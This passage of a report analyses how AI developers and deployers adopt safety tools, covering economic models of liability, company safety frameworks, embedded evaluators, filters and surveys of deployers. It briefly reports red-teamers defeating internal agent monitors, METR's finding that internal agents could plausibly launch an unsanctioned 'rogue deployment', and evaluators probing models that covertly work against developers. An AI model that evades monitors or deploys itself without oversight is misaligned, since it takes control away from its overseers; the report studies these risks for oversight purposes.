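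Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs that Laufer and colleagues use and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Changing the bargaining is enough to remove the effect. Suppose the costs stay quadratic, but after the developer has done its work, the two firms negotiate a lump-sum payment from the deployer that splits the remaining gains equally. The deployer keeps all the revenue from any further safety, so it adds 0.5. The developer adds 0.25, which brings safety to 0.75, and no minimum below that level lowers it.

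The change comes from how the developer is paid. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms set the developer's share of revenue in advance, so a developer that leaves work to the deployer avoids the cost of that work and keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, and in the variant with a lump sum, the fee depends on how much work the developer has saved the deployer, so a developer that does less earns less, even when a rule requires the deployer to make up the difference.

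Contracts that pay developers for finished safety work could therefore prevent some backfiring. Contracts that set a price per token before the developer decides how good its filter will be are closer to the arrangement that backfires. Real contracts probably fall between the two, since a developer can change its safeguards during a contract but wants the customer to renew.

### Meeting the visible requirement and stopping there

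In Burnat and Davidson's model, the developer chooses how much to do to prevent harm (mitigation) and how easily others can check the AI model (auditability), for example through its documentation. The deployer cannot make the product safer and can only look for evidence of harm, which helps it claim compensation or threaten to leave. Deployers adopt the AI model only if its auditability reaches a minimum that they can see.

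The developer meets this minimum exactly, because going beyond it would cost money and make harm easier to prove. It decides how much to mitigate based on the penalties it expects, which depend on evidence. If a deployer is locked in, evidence gives it little leverage, so it monitors less. The developer then expects smaller penalties and prevents less harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that a firm meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

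In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 − e, where e is mitigation. Auditability is at its minimum of 0.2. If s is the cost of switching, m is monitoring and Δ is the strength of independent audits, then

m = (0.6 − e) × e^(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

e = 1 − e^(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

where the e with an exponent is the usual mathematical constant. Dividing by 1 + s represents lock-in, so a deployer with s = 9 has only a tenth of the leverage it would have if it could switch freely. The best mitigation for society is 0.6, which removes the harm entirely.

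| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only (switching is easier) | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Combined reform | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability more than triples the intensity of monitoring but reduces expected harm by only about 27%, because even a deployer that monitors closely finds limited evidence. In the combined case, the developer expects to pay so much for each harm that it would choose a mitigation of at least 1.18, but it stops at 0.6 because that already prevents all harm. The deployer then stops monitoring because there is nothing to find.

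The audits alone produce this result. Harm would also fall to zero with s at 9, and any Δ above about 0.42 would be enough. Portability matters when audits are weaker. With Δ at 0.2, expected harm is about 0.19 if the deployer is locked in and 0.14 if switching is easier. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can itself become proxy compliance if auditors lack independence or access, so the audits a regulator orders may have much less than their full effect.

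The reforms also raise the developer's costs and expected penalties from 0.12 in the first setting to 0.14 in the second and 0.20 in the third. A developer that gains only 0.15 from the customer would give up the sale in the third setting. Burnat and Davidson don't calibrate the example to real firms, but they suggest testing the mechanism by checking whether, as deployers integrate a model more deeply, their monitoring declines and harmful incidents become more common while the documentation stays as good as before.

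### How locked in deployers are

A deployer that has built a product around one model has to do extra work to switch to another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists tasks such as setting up coding agents again, renewing access policies and replacing tests tuned to the old model's behaviour, but adds that a large enough difference in price or performance can still make switching worthwhile. For a safety team, replacing the tests may be the hardest part, since a filter or monitor that suits one model may work badly on another.

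*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures from other sources showing that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year. Over roughly the same period, the share of enterprises using three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. Many firms thus have several suppliers but seldom replace one. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that popular applications on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface, used several models at once. OpenRouter's users probably find switching easier than most.

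Having several suppliers doesn't make each product easy to move between them. A bank may use one developer's model for customer service and another's for coding, yet be unable to switch either product quickly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes that software for routing requests between models may lower switching costs over time, but that products built around one model's features or a customised version of it remain dependent on its developer. Lock-in therefore varies between a firm's products, as does the depth of its safety tools.

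Developers may be unable to profit from safety unless customers face some friction in switching between them. In Tsoy's extension to several developers, if switching is frictionless, developers cut fees until none makes a profit. With enough friction for them to stay in business, competition lowers fees but does not change investment in safety.

### A filter inside a hosted model

In the example with 50 deployers, setting up a filter costs $1m if the developer hosts the model and installs the filter for everyone, and $50m if each deployer installs its own. The developer has less of an advantage in running costs, because the computing a filter needs grows with traffic whoever pays for it. Tsoy's model treats safety work as a one-off collection of data, so it describes setting up a filter better than running one.

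The developer can also use the model's internal activity, which the cheapest filters rely on and deployers usually cannot see. To represent this in the example from Laufer and colleagues, suppose that safety work costs the deployer ten times as much as it costs the developer. Without rules, the final product's safety level is 0.275, and the developer provides 0.25 of it. A minimum that applies only to the deployer lowers safety if it is set between about 0.16 and 0.275. In the worst case, safety falls by about 42% instead of a quarter. Rules aimed only at deployers are therefore riskiest where the developer is much better placed to do the work.

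Deployers quickly notice when a hosted filter refuses a legitimate customer, but they may never learn of a harmful answer it let through. Their complaints will therefore probably push the developer towards a looser filter. A deployer that asks only whether the model has a filter sets a visible minimum that allows proxy compliance, but it could test the filter with its own requests.

Anthropic's decision to build filters into its hosted models looks like what Tsoy predicts, but it's weak evidence for his explanation. The filters mainly guard against catastrophic misuse, which would cost few deployers money, so Anthropic probably didn't add them to charge higher fees. It may have been protecting its reputation, anticipating regulation or acting on its own view of the danger.

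### An open-weight model with no filter

Deployers of an open-weight model must add any filter themselves, so in Tsoy's model each does all the work needed to reach its target. The ten deployers in the earlier example would still reach 8, but at a total cost of 70 units instead of 60.25. If the developer of a hosted model had so many customers that it went beyond their targets, products built on the open-weight model would be less safe as well as more expensive to protect. A small deployer with a low target, like the dental practice, would lose the 2.5 it got from the hosted model and add only enough to reach 2.

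A weak minimum safety requirement for deployers does less damage when the developer earns nothing from an open-weight model. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, such a developer does no safety work, so the minimum cannot lead it to do less. The deployer keeps all the revenue and chooses a safety level of 0.5 on its own, so a minimum of 0.49 has no effect. Open-weight developers that invest in safety for their reputation, or to attract customers to a paid service, could still cut back.

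Open weights also affect how easily a deployer can switch models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) argues that published settings and tools can let a deployer reuse parts of its testing when it moves to another model. But the experience it gains with one family of models makes staying with that family easier, so openness can encourage both staying and leaving. Even if leaving is easy, Burnat and Davidson's mechanism fits poorly, because the developer may have no contract with the deployer and receive no payment that the deployer could withhold. The deployer in their analysis also cannot add a filter, which the user of an open-weight model needs to do.

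### What the models leave out

All three models describe a single round of decisions, so they cannot predict when anyone will adopt. They also include at most two kinds of firm, but an AI agent may depend on suppliers of data and tools as well as its developer and deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a contract can divide losses between the developer and the deployer, but an injured outsider has no say in it. In Tsoy's main model and the one by Laufer and colleagues, harm to outsiders affects decisions only through fines, lost sales or damaged reputations.

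This omission matters most for catastrophic harm, which none of the three models covers. Suppose that in Burnat and Davidson's example the harm were 100 times as large and mitigation cost ten times as much, but the penalty stayed the same because the developer is judgment-proof. Removing the harm entirely would cost 1.8 and prevent an expected loss of 60. Even with easier switching and full independent audits, the developer would choose a mitigation level of only 0.14, leaving a 46% chance of harm.

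The models also assume that safety efforts add up, so that a deployer can make up for safety work the developer did not do. But deployers' filters cannot stop a misuser who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without a filter. Only the developer can prevent that, by keeping dangerous weights private. In Tsoy's model the developer has no financial reason to do so, because the deployers who pay its fees would not bear the losses from this misuse.

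## Which AI developers adopted which safety tools, and when

The firms that train the most capable models announce much of their safety work, so outsiders can roughly date it. But a firm may use a tool for months before mentioning it, or use it less than its announcement suggests. The table gives the order that the public record supports. It includes safety frameworks, though these are promises to use safety tools rather than tools themselves. A framework is a written policy on which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

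| | Earliest | Later | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver, 2024; Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, by 2025 | Mistral and Zhipu AI had none at the end of 2025 |
| Tests by outsiders | OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2023 | Google and Meta, no later than early 2026 | Six companies promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
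| Filters against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Downloaded copies of open-weight models |
| Monitoring of the firm's own agents | Anthropic, no later than March 2026 | OpenAI, across most uses by November 2026 | Independent figures on how much activity the monitors cover |

### Twelve frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. That same month METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, described the basic parts of such policies and explained why it found them promising. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to publish their own by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's list from February 2025 also includes Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had a framework. The *International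 AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same number for companies that published or updated one during 2025.

Many firms published around February 2025 because they had promised to. Neither the threshold model nor the epidemic model produces such a jump without an outside push.

None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and Mistral, a French one, signed the Seoul commitments but are not among the twelve. Meta published a framework even though it had released open-weight models, so the fact that Zhipu AI and Mistral also publish such models does not alone explain their absence. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI.

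A firm can publish a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have reached 54%.

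The frameworks were weakest in the parts that should have let outsiders check whether companies kept their commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly justifying the change.

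Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure what companies wrote down. A firm may test its models thoroughly despite having a vague framework, or ignore a precise one. The scoring also involves judgement, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

### Outside evaluators before 2026

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, did some of this testing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots. The testers thought that to judge GPT-4 reliably, they would need to test the final version and train it further themselves.

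Two years later this kind of testing had become routine at OpenAI. Its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) list the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. These testers received both early versions and launch candidates. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic argued that such tests work better when organisations compare findings, because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

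Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release without asking the developer, so a published test of a Chinese model does not show that its developer has adopted outside evaluation. OpenAI sought outside advice before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a misuser could turn the model into, and METR recommended changes to these experiments.

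All this work left outsiders heavily dependent on what the companies chose to show them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely mostly on information from the company and can judge only a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's claims and look at the organisation as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at the first level, recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considered the third and fourth not yet feasible.

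In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went some way towards the second level. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's main conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that runs without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). The terms still favoured the companies, because each approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

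### Filters and monitors

Anthropic first ran live filters on a major model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 to block help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI first did so in July, on an agent built into ChatGPT. Anthropic adopted its filter before a cheap-to-run version was available, which suggests that it valued the filter for more than the losses it could expect to avoid.

Filters have since spread from biology to hacking. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes Anthropic's October 2026 account of its safeguards, in which the company admits that they sometimes block legitimate researchers and defenders. These users can apply for an exemption, but the review can take days or weeks.

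An open-weight developer can publish a filter but cannot make deployers use it. Meta first released Llama Guard, a classifier that deployers can run alongside a model, in December 2023. A count of developers that have published a filter would include Meta, but thousands of deployers decide how much the filter is used.

Less is public about monitoring, because it happens inside the firm. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also found new weaknesses. So both companies had working monitors, but a determined insider could get past them.

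### The July breach as a shock

An incident such as the July breach of Hugging Face can change how much a firm values a monitor, even if the monitor and its price stay the same.

Suppose the invented developer with $1bn to lose is considering a monitor with the same costs and effects as the cheaper filter. It thinks the yearly chance of a disastrous incident is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. The monitor would then save it $495,000 a year on average, slightly less than the $500,000 of computing it needs, so the developer never adopts it. If a rival with similar systems has such an incident within a year, the developer should raise its probability that the chance is 0.1% from 50% to 91%. The monitor's expected gain, after computing costs, rises to about $326,000 a year, and the developer adopts it in about eight months.

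Outside evaluation also changed, because the breach exposed its limits. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the nonprofit Apollo Research, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The inquiry into the breach had much less access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

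Another shock followed the breach in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. thezvi's commentary *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes the breach as speeding up public concern and the resignation as the tipping point for that concern. It quotes a pollster who found that voters' attention to AI had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. The breach therefore does not explain everything that happened after July.

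Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a joint standards body before September's alarm. An essay published in July by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had prompted the talks.

### Promises in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

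On 29 September, the White House extended the idea to more firms when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check those controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator or auditor, and have its board review the results. The accord sets no penalty for companies that don't meet these commitments.

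### What the companies had done by early December

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

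A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names its evaluators as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

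*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, details Apollo's terms, and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares both with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six researchers, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
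| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour; staff whom OpenAI approves in advance | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records |
| Company's control over publication | Can request removal of a few narrow categories, such as customer data, but cannot block a report | Can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

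Transluce warned that its access is not comparable to that of an "employee-like" assessor. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Transluce plans to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

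METR's role at Anthropic seems closest to Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance. Its earlier work there is an example of what long access can produce. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. One of Anthropic's founders pointed out that this work had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

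The other signatories had made less visible progress. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that all six signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards and a first board review by 31 January 2027. It doesn't mention any auditor already hired by Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord had set deadlines for these four firms, but it was not yet clear whether it had led them to adopt the measures.

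### Too few evaluators

The number of available evaluators may limit how many firms can embed them. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The six researchers at Anthropic are therefore more than 12% of its staff. If all six signatories wanted a team of that size, METR would need 36 people, more than 70% of its staff. It also needs staff to test models before release and investigate incidents.

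METR has found it easier to raise money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71m over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6m in all of 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years. For instance, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17m for the group in October 2024, more than it received from all donors that year. Even so, the increase is large, and hiring has not kept pace. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said the group struggles to find enough researchers despite the money.

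The threshold and epidemic models both assume that a firm can have any tool it wants, so neither accounts for the shortage of evaluators. If evaluators are scarce, some firms that have reached their adoption threshold must wait, and the shape of the adoption curve then depends on how fast evaluators can train staff. A regulator that subsidised demand would mostly lengthen the queue. Firms may also turn to less experienced evaluators, so adoption could broaden while the quality of each evaluation fell.

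The need for independence further limits the supply of evaluators. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies they assess, though they use computing provided by those companies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but has said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator might lose business after an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Waiting periods would protect independence but make it harder to hire people who already know how models work.

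Even well-funded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three staff members for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the dismissed employees reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Such fear would reduce what evaluators learn from the same formal access.

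### What explains the order

Firm size poorly explains the order in which developers published safety frameworks, although it was one of the best predictors of machine tool adoption. Anthropic published before Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are all far larger, and Magic, a start-up, published before Microsoft and Amazon. A rank effect based on exposure fits better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of the most capable models and were the first three to publish, and a firm with weaker models has less to gain from the same precautions. But Anthropic may also have gone first because its leaders cared more about the danger. In the timing rule, a strong preference for safety has the same effect as a higher yearly benefit, so the two explanations cannot be told apart from the dates.

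Lack of information explains little of why companies' safety frameworks score low. Each company can read all the others' frameworks, so if firms adopted whatever they knew about, most would score close to the 54% that a firm could reach by copying. The median score is a third of that. Learning may matter more for monitors, which rivals cannot see, and evaluators may spread some of the knowledge. METR tested Anthropic's monitors in March and OpenAI's in October, and could use what it learned at Anthropic to help OpenAI without revealing any secrets.

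Rivalry fits the events of September best. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within a day, and experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought that both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a reputation for safety more valuable. Pledges are easier for customers to see and for rivals to match than the quality of an evaluator's access. OpenAI's narrower terms are consistent with the theory of proxy compliance, but also with a cautious first trial. The 2027 follow-up will be more informative than the pilot.

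The July breach best explains why OpenAI expanded its monitoring, since it happened at OpenAI, exposed a gap in that monitoring, and came weeks or months before the change. It explains less about which firms took part in outside evaluation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with METR for years, and Google and Meta had given it access months before the breach. The incidents seem to have led firms that had already adopted safety tools to use them more, while the accord, and the Seoul commitments before it, brought in firms that had not.

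There are too few firms to settle the question. A random guess at which two of the six signatories would embed evaluators first would be right one time in 15, and none of the theories here made its prediction in advance. The firms are also not independent cases, because they watch each other, share evaluators and were affected by the same events that summer.

The next adoption dates will not help much to tell firms apart either. The accord gives all six companies the same deadline, so firms with very different costs and benefits may all announce an auditor in the same week of December, as many did with frameworks around February 2025. Differences will instead show up in how many staff an auditor can interview, which models it can test, and how much of its report the company removes.

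## How widely and how deeply firms that deploy AI use safety tools

Few deployers announce which safety tools they use, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. Most surveys measure how many firms use a tool but not how deeply they use it. Several of the best-known surveys are run by consultancies that sell advice on AI. Official surveys and academic studies are more reliable, but each covers only some kinds of firm or tool.

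### British businesses and American hospitals

The widest official count is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of 2,112 businesses. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, which is about 7% of all businesses. A third of the group had no plans for such practices, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

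Some firms in the group did not use AI yet, since only 21% of all businesses had adopted any AI tools. Even if every firm with such practices already used AI, they would make up only about 35% of AI users. The share with a safety tool is probably lower, because a written rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot could count as a practice.

American hospitals show more clearly how deeply firms use safety tools. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey that the American Hospital Association ran from April to September 2024, with funding from ASTP, the US health department's technology office. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The table gives the share of those hospitals that evaluated their models.

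| Check | Year | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2023 | 80% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 2024 | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 2023 | 73% | 44% |
| Bias | 2024 | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 2024 | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that tested any model for bias hardly changed between the two years, but among those that did, the share that tested all or most of their models rose from about 60% to 77%. A survey that asked only whether hospitals tested for bias would have missed this increase.

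These figures probably make hospitals look more careful than they are. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and those that had neglected their AI may have been less willing to answer. Among hospitals that used AI, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested it for accuracy, and only about 3% reported no testing. Respondents were usually chief information officers, and a hospital is unlikely to test thoroughly if its chief information officer doesn't know whether it tests at all.

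Predictive models are also easier to test than chatbots or agents. A hospital can compare a predicted risk with what later happened to the patient, but it has no such simple check on an agent that books appointments and writes to insurers.

### How firms check their agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing of agents costs too much for most deployers, because nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. It also warns that people who review only an agent's finished output will miss some of its errors.

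Deployers rely heavily on people to evaluate AI agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. People did most of the evaluation for 74% of these agents. They also found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark and instead compared versions on live users or asked experts for feedback.

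Many teams reduce risk by restricting their agents. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams in the interviews often released an agent to their own staff first, because mistakes did less damage there and colleagues could catch them. These precautions, like a good sandbox, make a monitor less valuable, so a firm with a tightly restricted agent may have good reason not to buy one yet.

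Human review becomes shallower if AI use grows faster than the number of reviewers. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 200 tasks a day, which takes almost seven hours. If the number of tasks quadruples, the firm must hire three more reviewers or cut the time per task to 30 seconds. Growth on this scale is realistic. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces, and found that the amount of text it produced for organisations that had adopted it by June 2025 grew roughly fourfold by March 2026.

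Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026) breaks protections down by type. In March and April 2026, Georgian, an investment firm, asked 252 technical decision-makers at companies that sell software to other businesses, "Which AI guardrails does your organization currently have in place?"

| Guardrail | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A person approves actions | 75% |
| Sandboxes | 56% |
| Limits based on the user's or agent's role | 48% |
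| Monitoring and audit logs | 46% |
| Lists of permitted actions | 40% |
| Rules that software enforces automatically | 29% |
| None | 6% |

Of these firms, 94% had guardrails, but only 46% had any monitoring. Even the 46% may overstate how many firms monitor their AI, because it includes audit logs, which may go unread until something goes wrong.

### Surveys by consultancies and a professional body

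Four other surveys come from organisations that sell related services: McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) and ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). ISACA is a professional association for IT audit, security and risk workers.

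| Survey | Who answered | When | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | December 2025 to January 2026 | Maturity of "responsible AI" practices, on four levels | Average of 2.3; about 30% at level 3 or above on controls for agents |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | August to September 2025 | Whether the company has a mature model for governing autonomous agents | 21% do |
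| EY | 500 senior staff at US technology firms with at least 5,000 employees | 30 January to 17 February 2026 | Share of departments' AI projects without formal approval or oversight | 52% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security, privacy and technology professionals | Early 2026 | Whether the organisation has a formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% do; 25% have no active policy |

McKinsey, Deloitte and EY advise companies on managing AI, and ISACA used the announcement of its results to promote its courses and three new credentials in AI audit, security and risk. All four gain if readers conclude that firms need help. This interest may affect which questions a sponsor asks and which results it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

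None of the four headline figures counts safety tools. Deloitte's 21% is also a poor estimate of how many firms that use agents have some protection. Many of the other 79% may have had few agents to govern, since 74% of companies in the same survey planned to deploy agents within two years. The 79% would also include any company that had a monitor but considered it immature.

About 70% of the executives EY surveyed reported a centralised system for approving AI and setting its guardrails, yet they estimated that 52% of departmental projects ran without formal approval or oversight.

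ISACA's poll also suggests that written policies do not prepare organisations for incidents. Of those who answered, 56% did not know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour (ISACA, 2026). Norton (2026), an ISACA board officer, reports in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* that only 12% said their organisation regularly tested its procedures for shutting down or overriding AI. The 56% is not the share of organisations that would be slow, because some respondents, such as privacy specialists, may not know what their security team can do.

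ISACA (2026) surveyed 681 professionals in Europe between 6 and 22 February. About 40% said people approved most AI actions beforehand, and another 26% said people reviewed them afterwards. Only 21% thought their organisation could halt an AI system within half an hour.

### Large firms and regulated sectors

Large firms use more AI, so they have more to protect with safety tools. In *The state of AI in 2026*, another McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At companies with at least $1bn in revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% at smaller companies. According to official figures quoted by Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 19.8% of American firms used AI in some business function in spring 2026, compared with 35.3% of firms with at least 250 employees.

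Earlier investment matters as well as size. Among listed American companies, Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise customers were larger and more valuable than other firms and spent more heavily on research and administration. Most of these researchers work for OpenAI, and the others were paid contractors. Their data miss firms that use a competitor's product, so the results apply better to OpenAI's customers than to AI users in general.

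Large firms are also more likely than small ones to adopt safety practices. DSIT found that 48% of British businesses overall used security monitoring tools or monitored what users did, compared with 80% of medium-sized businesses and 91% of large ones. These measures are not specific to AI. Chang and colleagues found that among hospitals using AI, large and medium-sized ones were more likely than small ones to test it locally for accuracy and bias.

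*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports a study that found local testing was more common in hospitals with high operating margins, hospitals in larger systems and hospitals that built their own models. The researchers suggested that other hospitals might skip thorough testing because of its cost, because they lack technical staff or financial incentives, or because they believe that the risk is low or that nobody requires testing.

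Sharing the set-up cost alone could bring adoption forward by years. In the timing example, a hospital that gained $50,000 a year from a tool would wait 6.9 years for the set-up cost to fall. If ten such hospitals in one system shared a single $1m set-up today, each would pay $100,000. Each hospital's adoption threshold would then be $40,000 a year, so all ten would adopt immediately.

These patterns fit the rank effect, but they are a weak test of it. Larger firms also have more contact with other users, more demanding customers and more specialists, so the epidemic model could predict a similar gap. Karshenas and Stoneman had adoption dates for individual plants, but the surveys of deployers give only shares at one or two dates.

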